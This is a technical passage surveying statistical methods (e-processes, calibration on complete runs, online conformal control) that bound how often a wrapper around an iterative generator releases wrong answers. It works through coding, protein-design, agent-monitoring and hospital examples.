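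The results with fewer visible tests suggest that task 74 is not an isolated case. With ten tests, the reported figures imply that a perfect score multiplies the evidence by about 1.18, so the evidence can reach 5 within ten steps only if all ten scores are at or very near the maximum. Under dominance, at most about one infeasible task in 2 million would reach 5, yet the false-release rate in this setting was 9%. That rate is still below the guarantee's 20% limit, even though the dominance premise failed.

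Other models also repeat their mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight independent answers per problem from two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, turning reasoning on raised this rate from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

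If an evaluator grades only the final answer, and always grades it the same way, it will accept a wrong answer it accepted before whenever that answer recurs. At a recurrence rate near 50%, this would happen far more often than the 21.2% that dominance allows after a score of 29 in the coding study. The comparison is loose because Althoubi's samples involve no feedback, and a failed test might lead a generator to abandon its first mistake, though it didn't on task 74.

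Better models may help less than their accuracy suggests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found, on benchmarks that include MBPP+, that stronger models less often write programs that pass the standard tests but fail the extended ones. Althoubi's models also made fewer errors with reasoning turned on, but the remaining errors were more alike. That similarity matters because dominance concerns only the tasks on which the pipeline still fails.

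### If the generator never changes its answer

Suppose the first score on each infeasible task is within the pool's limits, and the generator then submits the same program at every step. Up to 14.1% of infeasible tasks can start with a perfect score. The wrapper releases all of these by step 6 at $\alpha = 0.10$ and by step 7 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so the false-release rate can reach 14.1% at either setting.

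Without a step limit, the runs stuck at 29 would also cross, and the rate could reach at least 21.2% however small $\alpha$ is. At $\alpha = 0.01$, these runs would take 28 steps. A smaller $\alpha$ would only make the user wait longer for the same wrong program.

Every p-value in this example is valid on average over infeasible tasks, but not given the history. The stricter requirement of validity given the history can't simply be relaxed because, according to *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026), when the data-generating process may change over time, a running product stays valid if and only if every factor averages at most 1 given the history.

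### Why the pool check misses this

Cho and Sun checked their pool on ten infeasible tasks. Of the 88 programs, 10 (11.4%) had p-values at or below 0.20, below the permitted 20%. These were the programs with perfect scores, since only a perfect score gives a p-value that low.

Those ten could have come from ten different tasks or from a single run in which every program got a perfect score. If the other scores were low, the wrapper would release nothing in the first case, but in the second it would release a wrong program at step 6, which is a false release on one task in ten. The check gives 11.4% in both cases because it pools the steps and discards their order.

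A check that accounts for the history would replay each failed run and record whether its evidence ever reached 10. Ten tasks are far too few for this check. Even if the evidence reached 10 in none of them, the true rate of reaching it could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The pool has a similar weakness. Its 24 perfect scores may come from as few as three calibration runs, since one run can supply ten of them. The 14.1% limit could therefore depend on just three tasks, and a different set of calibration tasks might have given a very different limit.

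### What the drift theorem covers

Cho and Sun allow for some failure of the assumption with a drift theorem, which is useful for small drifts and short runs. It raises the limit from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1 + M\varepsilon)^T$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the p-values may stray, after any history, from a distribution under which $f$ averages at most 1. With $M = 4$, roughly the cap in $f$, a drift of 0.01 over ten steps raises a 10% limit to $0.10 \times 1.04^{10}$, or 14.8%. With the coding study's $M$ of 1.559, the same drift raises it to 11.7%.

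Repeating a mistake counts as a large drift. If the next score is certain to be 29, the p-value is certain to be 0.216, and $f$ averages 1.185. Any distribution under which $f$ averages at most 1 must put at least 24% of its probability on other scores, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.24. Even with $M = 1.559$, the theorem's bound on the false-release rate is then more than 200%. In the coding study, at $\alpha = 0.10$ and ten steps, the bound exceeds 100% once $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.17.

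The theorem is also fragile because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst history. One stubborn task in a thousand makes the bound useless, although it would barely change the actual false-release rate. Counting stubborn tasks gives a better bound. If dominance fails on a share $\rho$ of infeasible tasks and holds on the rest, then

$$P(D = 1 \mid F = 0) \le \rho + (1 - \rho)\alpha.$$

If task 74 were the only such task among the 30, $\rho$ would be 3.3% and a 10% limit would become 13%. But a team can estimate $\rho$ only from labelled runs of infeasible tasks, and 30 tasks are too few for a good estimate.

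### A feasible task with a wrong release

Even when dominance holds, it protects the user only on infeasible tasks. On task 643, where correct and wrong programs alternated, the evidence grew at every step, whether the program was correct or not. Which kind the wrapper releases depends on where the threshold happens to fall:

| $\alpha$ | Evidence needed | Release step | Evidence at release | Released program |
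|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.80 | Wrong |
| 0.20 | 5 | 7 | 7.48 | Correct |
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 8 | 8.87 | Wrong |
| 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 13.83 | Correct |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 21.57 | Correct |

The study used 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and all three led to correct programs. A team that picked 0.12 would have released an incorrect program, but that wouldn't count as a false release.

Cho and Sun point out that wrong programs contributed to the evidence on this task. On their log scale, which measures each score against the worst possible one, the evidence reached 12.09 over ten steps. Correct programs supplied 6.73 of that, well short of the 11.32 needed, and wrong programs supplied the other 44%. The evidence concerns whether the pipeline can solve the task, and a nearly correct program is reasonable evidence that it can. But the current program may still be the wrong one to release.

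### The case for the wrapper

The wrapper has performed better in practice than its theory guarantees. It stayed within its limits in every reported setting, including those with fewer tests or more aggressive bets, and made far fewer false releases than the Stability and entropy rules. Runs are usually short because every round takes time and money, and Cho and Sun stress that drift does limited damage over a short horizon. On task 74 at $\alpha = 0.10$, a ten-step limit was enough.

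Thirty tasks are weak evidence, though. If the loop had run for 14 steps at $\alpha = 0.10$ and task 74 had continued as before, there would have been at least one false release. One false release would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate from 9.5% to 14.9%. Supporting the 5% limit would take 59 infeasible tasks with no false releases, or about 350 held-out tasks at the study's mix of feasible and infeasible tasks.

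A harder pool offers some protection. The table shows the step at which the evidence would reach 10 if the score stayed constant and runs had no limit.

| Pool | 29 out of 30 at every step | 30 out of 30 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Top 65% of failures | 8 | 4 |
| Top 55% (used in the study) | 14 | 6 |
| Top 45% | 28 | 7 |
| Top 35% | Never | 10 |

With the top 35%, a score of 29 reduces the evidence, so the wrapper would never release a program on task 74, however long it ran. But no pool can help when a wrong program passes every visible test, because a correct program can't score higher. If a perfect score raises the evidence, the wrapper will release the wrong program after enough repetitions, and if it doesn't, the wrapper can never release anything.

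### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is for the wrapper to wait, once the evidence has reached $1/\alpha$, for a program that passes every visible test and release that one. This needs no new proof, because it only delays or cancels releases, so any false-release guarantee still holds. It would have prevented the release on task 74, and on task 643 with $\alpha = 0.12$ it would have released the correct program at step 9. It doesn't prevent the release of wrong programs that pass every visible test, and it suits only evaluators where a failed check proves an error.

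Another option is to count only distinct candidates, so that resubmitting a program adds no evidence. Dominance would then have to hold among new candidates. Given the history and the fact that the next program differs from all earlier ones, its score must be no more likely to be high than a score drawn from the pool. Comparing the programs' text probably wouldn't ensure this, because a generator can rename a variable and keep the flaw. Comparing their outputs on the visible tests would treat too many programs as duplicates, because all programs that pass every test give the same outputs. All correct programs together would then count only once, and the evidence from perfect scores would stop at 1.559.

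Restarting the loop from scratch removes the influence of earlier attempts but not the tendency to make the same mistake. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran each question 20 times on models that write by refining a whole noisy text rather than adding one word at a time. It found 78 cases in which the answers were highly consistent but the most common one was wrong. In 77 of them, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer. To multiply evidence across restarts, a team would have to show that the pool's limits hold for each infeasible task separately, not just on average.

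If the team used new visible tests at every step, a repeated program would be scored afresh each time. Suppose a program fails one possible test in 30, as the task 74 programs did on the visible set. It would pass 30 new random tests about 36% of the time, which is still above the 14.1% that dominance allows. The team would need to know a minimum rate at which any wrong program fails a random test, and ordinary software has no such minimum.

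Averaging the factors instead of multiplying them removes the need for validity given the history. An average of e-values is valid under any dependence, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, so a team that fixes the number of steps in advance needs each factor to be valid only on average over infeasible tasks. But an average can't exceed its largest term, which here is 1.559, and the threshold is 10, so the wrapper would never release. To release anything, it would need a higher cap in $f$ and an evaluator that almost never gives a wrong program a perfect score.

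Other methods allow any dependence between rounds and require independence only between tasks. Hegazy and colleagues use labelled runs, while Cho and Sun, in their later paper, use expert verdicts on the first answer to pass the evaluator in each run.

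## What do logs of complete runs guarantee?

A generator that repeats its mistakes makes the scores within a run depend on each other, but it doesn't make one run depend on another. If a team runs the same pipeline on many similar tasks, the complete runs can be exchangeable even when the steps inside them are not. If they are, the team can treat each labelled run as one data point, and the guarantee holds however the steps within a run depend on each other.

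### One number per run

Research on robot navigation shows why it matters whether calibration uses single steps or complete runs. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies agents that follow written directions through a building and ask for help when unsure. At each step the method produces a set of plausible next moves, and a route is covered if every set contains the right move. Calibrating on individual steps, as if they were separate examples, missed the target share of covered routes in most tests. ENCP instead records one number per calibration route, the worst score the right move received at any step, and sets the threshold from those numbers. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the average share of covered routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

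Language-model agents have the same problem. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), calibrating each step better doesn't guarantee that the whole run is calibrated, because later steps depend on earlier decisions.

### A threshold from failed runs

A similar calculation gives a simple release rule. The derivation uses standard steps but doesn't come from any of the papers discussed. The rule works with any running measure of evidence, whether or not it is an e-process, such as the $E_t$ in Cho and Sun's wrapper.

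1. Run the pipeline to its last step on a set of calibration tasks, apply the stronger check, and keep the $m$ runs in which every candidate was wrong.
2. Record the highest evidence that each failed run reached, $M_1, \dots, M_m$.
3. Let $k$ be $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, and let the threshold $c$ be the $k$-th smallest of these values. If $k$ is larger than $m$, release nothing.
4. On a new task, release the first candidate at which the evidence is above $c$.

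A false release can happen only if the new run is a failed run whose highest evidence, $M_{\text{new}}$, is above $c$. At least $k$ of the recorded values must then be below $M_{\text{new}}$. Among any $m+1$ values, at most $m+1-k$ have $k$ others below them. If the failed runs are exchangeable, $M_{\text{new}}$ is equally likely to be any of the $m+1$ values, so

$$P(D = 1 \mid F = 0) \le \frac{m+1-k}{m+1} \le \alpha.$$

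The rule needs at least 9 failed runs for $\alpha = 0.10$ and 19 for $\alpha = 0.05$, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $m$. Mouzouni gives the same minimum for conformal thresholds in general and notes that it does not depend on how good the model is.

In Cho and Sun's runs on 30 infeasible held-out tasks, the highest evidence was 5.47, on task 74, where the generator repeated its mistake ten times. If a team calibrated on these 30 runs with $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ would be 30 and the threshold would be 5.47. On a task where every program gets a perfect visible score, the evidence passes 5.47 at step 4 but doesn't reach 20, the threshold from Ville's inequality, until step 7. On task 598, the pipeline would release a program at step 5 instead of step 8. The calibrated threshold is lower because it reflects how failed runs of this pipeline behave within ten steps, while Ville's inequality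 covers every e-process and run length.

If the operator later allows 15 steps, the old threshold no longer has a guarantee, because the calibration runs cover only ten. Stubborn errors can't make the rule invalid, but they can make it useless. Suppose 20% of failed runs repeat a program with a perfect score. With enough calibration runs and $\alpha = 0.10$, the threshold rises to the highest value any run can reach, and the wrapper never releases.

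The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets. With nine failed runs, there can be a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) that all nine have unusually low recorded values and the true false-release rate is above 10%. A team with 22 failed runs can bring this chance below 10%, but only if it uses the highest recorded value as its threshold, which is stricter than the rule above requires.

Collecting nine failed runs takes about 53 runs if 17% of tasks are infeasible, as in Cho and Sun's study. The team can stop checking a run at its first correct candidate, since that run hasn't failed. At the rates in their study, stopping early takes roughly 140 to 200 checks, instead of 530 to check every candidate.

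With a small change, the rule also covers wrong releases on feasible tasks. For every labelled run, the team records the highest evidence at any step where the candidate was wrong, or zero if no candidate was wrong. For task 643, where correct and wrong programs alternated, this value is 8.87, from step 8. The pipeline can release a wrong candidate only if that candidate's evidence is above $c$, so the same argument limits the joint risk to $\alpha$.

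### Betting on which score is new

Hegazy and colleagues also calibrate on whole runs, but their method can accept several candidates from one run. At each round, they test the null hypothesis that the current candidate is wrong. They need a verdict on every candidate in every logged run.

Suppose a new run has reached round $t$, and $N$ of the logged runs had a wrong candidate at that round. The method shuffles the new candidate's score together with the scores of those $N$ wrong candidates. A bettor who doesn't know which score is new divides one dollar among the $N+1$ scores, placing $b_i$ on score $i$. The e-value for the round is the bettor's payout, which is $N+1$ times the amount placed on the new score.

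If the new candidate is wrong, its score is exchangeable with the others and is equally likely to be in any position. The expected payout is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N+1} \frac{1}{N+1}\,(N+1)\,b_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N+1} b_i \le 1,$$

which proves that the e-value is valid. If the new candidate is right, its score may stand out, and a good bettor will put more money on it.

The best strategy is to bet in proportion to the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely each score is for a right candidate than for a wrong one. The true ratio is unknown, so the method uses an estimate $\hat L$ from the logs:

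$$E_t = (N+1)\,\frac{\hat L(W_t)}{\hat L(W_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat L(W_i)}.$$

Here $W_t$ is the new candidate's score, or a short window of recent scores, and the $W_i$ are the logged ones. If there are 99 logged failures, the new score's estimated ratio is 20, and the ratios for the logged scores add up to 80, then the e-value is $100 \times 20/100 = 20$. With 99 logged failures, the e-value can never exceed 100, however large the new score's ratio is.

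A poor estimate weakens the evidence but leaves it valid, as long as the estimation treats all $N+1$ scores alike. To ensure this, Hegazy and colleagues estimate each score's ratio without using that score. They also prove that the loss compared with the ideal likelihood-ratio test shrinks as the number of logged failures grows.

### Accepting candidates without multiplying evidence

Each of these e-values is valid on average over runs, but not necessarily given the earlier rounds of the same run, so multiplying them would bring back the problem of repeated mistakes. Hegazy and colleagues instead use online e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values that arrive one at a time.

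The procedure divides the error budget among the rounds, giving round $s$ a share $\gamma_s$, with shares that add up to 1. After round $t$, it accepts every candidate $s$ for which

$$E_s \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_s\,k_t},$$

where $k_t$ is the largest number $k$ such that at least $k$ candidates so far pass with $k$ in place of $k_t$. If there is no such number, it accepts nothing. When two candidates qualify together, each needs only half the evidence that one would need alone. The procedure can also go back and accept a candidate from an earlier round, which the release wrapper can't do.

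The proof for a single acceptance uses Markov's inequality. The chance that round $s$ has a wrong candidate with an e-value of at least $1/(\alpha\gamma_s)$ is at most $\alpha\gamma_s$, and these chances add up to at most $\alpha$. The rounds can depend on each other in any way.

Long runs require very strong evidence. With 30 rounds, equal shares and $\alpha = 0.05$, accepting only one candidate requires an e-value of 600. A log of 199 runs can't produce an e-value above 200, so the procedure could never accept exactly one candidate.

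### Tuning the schedule on past runs

To make the procedure less strict, Hegazy and colleagues multiply every share by a scale $\lambda$, which they choose using a second set of labelled runs. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the required evidence and usually ends the loop sooner.

A larger $\lambda$ can also reduce errors. On task 643, a threshold of 8.3 released a wrong program at step 8, while a lower threshold of 5 released a correct one at step 7. Ordinary conformal risk control doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a looser setting never has a smaller loss. One safe but sometimes wasteful fix, the envelope method, counts a run as an error at a given $\lambda$ if any smaller $\lambda$ would have caused an error.

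Suppose a team has 19 labelled runs, each ending with at most one release, and a target of 10%. Counting the new run, there are 20 runs, so the budget is two wrong releases. The new run might use one of them. The letters stand for the runs that end in a wrong release at each setting:

| Scale $\lambda$ | Runs with a wrong release | Runs the envelope method counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E, F |
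| 4 | D | D, E, F |
| 2 | E | E, F |
| 1 | F | F |

The envelope method has to choose $\lambda = 1$, the only setting with at most one counted error. Robust-core risk control, proposed by Hegazy and colleagues, chooses $\lambda = 4$. It starts with the largest $\lambda$ and builds a set of settings, adding a setting if the average loss over all 20 runs stays within the target, where each run's loss is its worst over the whole set. It can't add $\lambda = 8$, because that setting's three errors already exceed the budget. It adds the next setting, $\lambda = 4$, whatever happens on the new run, because run D and the new run contribute at most two errors in total. The method chooses the largest setting that is certain to be added, and releases nothing if there is none.

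The selection treats all 20 runs alike, so the new run's expected worst loss over the set equals the average, which is at most $\alpha$. The chosen setting belongs to the set, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$ too. This argument does not require the e-values to be valid. Once the team tunes the schedule, the e-values serve only as a useful score, and the guarantee depends on the runs being exchangeable.

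The final theorem limits the expected share of wrong candidates among those accepted, counting the share as zero when a run accepts none. The limit holds at any stopping time up to when the run reaches its target number of acceptances. For a wrapper that returns one answer, the theorem therefore bounds the joint risk, which the simple threshold rule can also limit.

### Tests on simulated runs and protein designs

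In the simulation by Hegazy and colleagues, the evaluator gradually becomes misleading. Ten centres lie on a circle, and one of them is the hidden target. A proposal is right if it is closer to the target than to any other centre. The evaluator at first gives a bonus to proposals near the target, then shifts the bonus to a neighbouring centre over 50 rounds. The generator moves towards high scores, so it drifts away from the target.

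Each of 20 repetitions used 100 runs to build the e-values, 500 to tune the schedule and 350 to test it. At a 10% target, the average share of wrong acceptances was 8.2% with robust-core tuning and 8.5% with the envelope method. Without tuning, the share was far lower, as expected, because a single acceptance required an e-value of 500 and 100 logged runs can't produce one above 101. At higher targets, robust-core tuning came closer to the target than the envelope method did. A separate simulation with noisier losses showed a clearer benefit.

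The protein experiment is more realistic. A motif is a short piece of protein with a fixed shape, and the generator has to design a supporting structure, or scaffold, around it. Hegazy and colleagues tested two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, in loops of 30 rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator proposes eight structures. After the first round, four are new and four continue from a half-finished version of the previous winner.
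2. A second model suggests eight amino-acid sequences for each structure.
3. ESMFold predicts how each of the 64 sequences would fold, and a score rewards confident predictions that match the intended structure.
4. The highest-scoring design becomes the round's candidate.

AlphaFold 3 then supplied the labels. A design counted as correct if AlphaFold 3 predicted its shape with high confidence, the motif matched its intended position to within 0.75 ångströms, and the scaffold matched to within 1.5 ångströms. Each generator produced 300 runs, so labelling took 9,000 AlphaFold 3 evaluations per generator. For each held-out run, 199 of the other runs supplied the e-values and the remaining 100 were used to tune the schedule.

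The share of wrong designs among those accepted rose as the target increased from 5% to 20%, but it was similar whether the loop was set to collect one, five or ten designs. Higher targets and larger collections both returned more designs, so a laboratory that wanted several could set the loop to collect more with little loss of accuracy.

The 300 runs came from only ten motif tasks, each with 30 combinations of scaffold lengths. Every held-out run therefore had 29 others from the same task among the remaining runs. The results support the method for new variants of familiar tasks, but a new motif would be a harder test of exchangeability.

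### Flagging runs that will fail

E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, monitors an agent as it works and flags runs likely to end in a wrong answer, so that the operator can stop them and save computation. It uses complete runs to limit the chance of the opposite error, which is flagging a run that would have succeeded.

At each step, the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far are for a failing run than for a successful one. It records the highest value of this likelihood ratio in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from those values. This resembles the rule for failed runs above, but it certifies with confidence $1-\delta$ that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. Only the final answer of each run needs a label.

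They tested six datasets and three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the results with a 40% limit on false alarms were:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score at face value | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Evaluator's score, threshold from whole runs | 12% | 36% |
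| E-valuator (estimated ratio, threshold from whole runs) | 31% | 78% |

The second method went slightly over the limit, probably because an estimated ratio isn't an exact e-process. A threshold set from complete runs doesn't need an exact e-process. On a set of competition mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

A limit on false alarms isn't a release guarantee. On HotpotQA, E-valuator left 22% of failing runs unflagged. If half of all runs succeed and a wrapper releases every unflagged answer, about 24% of its releases would be wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a team can swap the two hypotheses and limit missed failures instead. The team would then calibrate on failing runs and need at least 22 of them for $\alpha = \delta = 0.10$.

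### Release or escalate

In their November 2026 paper, Cho and Sun bound the release error rate itself, and they need at most one expert verdict per run. Each rule they consider has a score threshold and a limit on the number of rounds. The wrapper releases the first answer that reaches the threshold within the limit, and otherwise sends the task to a human expert. To choose a rule, a team does the following:

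1. For each pilot task, pick one of the thresholds at random and run the loop until an answer reaches it or the rounds run out.
2. If an answer reaches the threshold, ask an expert whether it is correct.
3. After a fixed number of verdicts, use the exact binomial method to test whether each rule's error rate is below $\alpha$, with a correction for testing many rules.
4. Among the rules that pass, choose the one that released the most answers. If none passes, send every task to experts.

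Each pilot task gives at most one answer that a given rule would have released. So if the tasks are independent, the verdicts on these answers are too, even if every attempt depends on the one before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the chosen rule's releases are wrong.

One verdict can count towards several rules. If the first answer to reach a threshold comes in round 3, every rule with that threshold and a limit of at least three rounds would have released it. A rule with a different threshold might have released another answer, so that rule needs its own verdicts.

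Their financial questions show why a team can't just run more rounds. The share of correct answers rose from 54% in the first round to 78% in the second and 89% in the tenth, so releasing every tenth answer would far exceed a 5% error limit. With $\delta = 0.10$, their method considered three thresholds and up to ten rounds, or 30 rules. Over 30 trials at each budget, the average release rates on held-out questions were:

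| Expert verdicts | Questions answered without an expert |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% |

These averages combine trials with all-or-nothing outcomes. With 1,000 verdicts, the method approved releasing at the first perfect score in 3 trials and sent everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved that rule in 29 trials. By the paper's formula, a ten-round rule with no errors would need about 88 verdicts on its own releases to be sure of approval. The total number needed is much larger because the pilot tasks are spread over three thresholds and perfect scores are rare.

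Cho and Sun also tested 1,676 harder questions. Of the answers that reached a threshold of 0.90 in the first round, 13% were wrong, compared with 25% of those that reached it later. Releasing at the first perfect score was wrong only 1.5% of the time, but the method never approved that rule at a 5% limit, even with 800 verdicts. At a 10% limit, it approved the rule in 22 of 30 trials.

The number of verdicts needed depends heavily on the gap between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In a simulation, 600 verdicts were enough when the gap was five percentage points, but a gap of one point took 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that any method that reliably meets both the error limit and a target release rate needs a number of verdicts that grows with the inverse square of the gap, even if it also has unlimited runs without verdicts.

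### What the labels cost, and when they expire

The methods need different labels because they bound different errors:

| Method | What needs a label | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from failed runs | Candidates up to the first correct one | False-release rate |
| Hegazy and colleagues | Every candidate | False discovery rate within a run |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | The final answer | Chance of flagging a run that would succeed |
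| Cho and Sun (November 2026) | The first answer to reach the threshold | Release error rate |

For a single released answer, the last method gives users the most relevant guarantee with the fewest labels per run. Labelling every candidate makes more sense when the stronger check is automatic, as with hidden tests or AlphaFold 3, or when the user wants several outputs from one run.

All four methods need fresh logs when the generator, the evaluator or the mix of tasks changes. In the navigation study, Feliren and colleagues found that coverage fell when the test routes were in buildings that the calibration routes hadn't included. However, if an update only lowers the evidence that failed runs reach, the threshold from old failed runs still limits false releases. The team can't tell whether an update did this without labelling new runs. Hegazy and colleagues suggest reweighting logged runs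 to account for a shift in tasks, but combining this with their tuning method remains an open problem.

Ordinary deployment records can't replace the old logs because the loop stops when the wrapper releases an answer. The records therefore lack the later candidates and the highest evidence the run would have reached. To collect complete runs, a team has to let some loops continue in the background after the user receives an answer. Cho and Sun's pilot runs can stop at the first passing answer, but a deployed rule produces such answers for only one threshold, so the team needs a new pilot to compare thresholds again.

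## What can feedback during deployment guarantee?

If a trusted verdict on each answer arrives after the release decision, for example from an expert who reviews the day's cases, the wrapper can keep adjusting its threshold as it works, so it doesn't have to depend on old labels. To keep the notation simple, suppose each task produces one answer and one score, which for a loop could be the last candidate and its score.

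### Moving the threshold after every verdict

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a one-line adjustment. They designed it for ranges of plausible values, such as a range for tomorrow's stock volatility, but the idea carries over to release. The wrapper releases answer $t$ if its score is at least $\lambda_t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 if it releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. After the verdict, it sets

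$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a wrong release raises the threshold 19 times as much as any other outcome lowers it.

Adding up the updates for $T$ tasks cancels every threshold except the first and last, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the wrapper releases nothing once the threshold passes 1, so the threshold can't rise above $1+\gamma$. The last term is therefore at most $(1+\gamma-\lambda_1)/(\gamma T)$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so in the long run at most a fraction $\alpha$ of tasks end in a wrong release. This holds without exchangeability or any assumption about the evaluator, even if an opponent chooses the tasks.

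A long run of correct answers can push the threshold far below 0, and the wrapper then needs many wrong releases to bring it back up. Not letting the threshold fall below 0 prevents this and preserves the upper limit.

### Why an average permits a bad start

With $\gamma = 0.005$, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and a starting threshold of 0.5, the identity allows an excess of about 10 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 1 point after 10,000.

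The identity limits the long-run joint risk but not the release error rate. Suppose the target is 5% and every answer is wrong but scores 0.9. The wrapper releases 85 answers in a row before the threshold passes 0.9, then about one in 20 after that. Over 10,000 tasks, wrong releases make up 5.8% of tasks, exactly as the identity requires, but 100% of releases.

Gibbs and Candès describe their bound as roughly tight just after the start, but results on real data can be better than the bound. On four stocks for which a fixed threshold failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive ranges' coverage stayed close to the 90% target over two-year windows. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but these translate into error rates only if the error rate changes smoothly with the threshold. According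 to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), a shrinking step size can keep the long-run guarantee and also let the threshold settle if the data turn out to be independent draws.

### Testing each threshold before using it

Khosravi and Huo reject long-run averages for their hypothetical hospital, because an early cluster of failures would already breach its contract. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, releases an answer only at a threshold that has passed a test. It works as follows:

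1. Fix a grid of $m$ thresholds and give each one evidence of 1.
2. When a new answer arrives, release it if it reaches the threshold in use. If no threshold has a certificate yet, withhold it.
3. Obtain the verdict, even if the wrapper withheld the answer.
4. For each threshold $q$ that the answer reaches, set the excess error $X_t(q)$ to $1-\alpha$ if the answer is wrong and $-\alpha$ if it is right. For the other thresholds, set it to 0.
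5. Multiply each threshold's evidence by $1 - b\,X_t(q)$, where $b$ is a bet chosen before the verdict.
6. Certify any threshold whose evidence reaches $m/\delta$, and use the most permissive certified threshold from the next task on.

The null hypothesis for each threshold is that it is unsafe, meaning its excess error averages at least 0 given the past. Under this hypothesis, the factor in step 5 averages at most 1 given the past, so the evidence is an e-process. The chance that an always-unsafe threshold ever gets a certificate is at most $\delta/m$, so the chance that any such threshold in the grid gets one is at most $\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a bet of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.025 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.525, so about 26 right answers make up for one wrong one.

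Step 4 ignores answers that a threshold would withhold, so the test applies to the release error rate. An earlier method, A-RCPS, instead counts errors as a share of all tasks. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation with a 10% target, A-RCPS kept errors to 4.2% of all tasks, but 14.7% of its releases were wrong.

### The bound and its conditions

Let $R_T$ be the share of wrong answers among the $N_T$ releases so far. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the following holds at every $T$ simultaneously:

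$$R_T \le \alpha + \bar\nu_T + c_1\sqrt{\frac{\ell_T}{N_T}} + c_2\,\frac{\ell_T}{N_T}, \qquad \ell_T = \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\log(eN_T + e).$$

Here $\bar\nu_T$ is an allowance for drift, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants whose values are not given in the theorem. Before the first release, $N_T$ counts as 1 in the denominators. For a sense of scale, Hoeffding's bound for a fixed number of releases, with $\delta = 0.10$, adds 10.7 percentage points after 100 releases and 1.1 after 10,000. A bound that holds at all times simultaneously has to be wider.

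The theorem has three conditions:

- **Predictable updates.** The team must fix the model, the score and the threshold for each task before it learns that task's verdict. It may retrain between tasks.
- **Monotone risk.** A more permissive threshold must never have a lower error rate than a stricter one. Khosravi and Huo recalibrate the score on held-out data to achieve this, but that doesn't ensure it for future data.
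- **Limited drift.** A threshold that was safe must stay safe, or become unsafe by no more than the drift allowance.

The drift condition matters most in practice, because certificates in the basic version are permanent. If an update to the hospital's model doubled its error rate, the wrapper would keep releasing at the old threshold. Another version discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart uses up about 100 to 400 tasks.

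In one of their live experiments, the most permissive safe threshold became stricter after three of seven model updates, and the estimated drift totaled 0.40. Their recipe sets the allowance to the total drift since the last restart. With the experiment's 40% target and no restart, the bound would be at least 80%, which is higher than the model's overall error rate of about 50%.

### How long until the first release?

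Before the first certificate, the wrapper releases nothing. Someone else has to do the work, while the team still pays for a verdict on every withheld answer. Khosravi and Huo prove that the expected wait for a safe threshold is at most

$$\frac{4\,(\log(m/\delta) + 1)}{\eta^2}$$

tasks. The safety margin $\eta$ is the probability that an answer reaches the threshold, times the gap between $\alpha$ and the error rate among such answers. They also prove that no method can beat the order $\log(1/\delta)/\eta^2$. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the wait, while demanding ten times more confidence adds only a fixed amount to the logarithm.

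With a 5% target, 15 thresholds and $\delta = 0.10$, the evidence has to reach 150. If half of all answers reach a threshold and 2% of those are wrong, $\eta$ is $0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.015$ and the formula gives about 107,000 tasks. The real wait is shorter, and the table estimates it from the average growth of the evidence, counting only answers that reach the threshold. "Best bet" assumes the team knew the true error rate in advance.

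| True error rate | Verdicts needed with the best bet | Verdicts needed with Khosravi and Huo's bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 1,800 |
| 2% | 410 | 5,100 |
| 3% | 1,030 | 11,500 |
| 4% | 4,400 | 46,000 |

Their rule sets the bet to the estimated gap divided by $(1-\alpha)^2$. At a 5% target, the bet never exceeds about 0.055, although the theory allows bets up to 1.05. In the example, the hospital would need about 5,100 verdicts on answers that reach the threshold, or 10,200 tasks in all. At 200 tasks a day, it would release nothing for about seven weeks.

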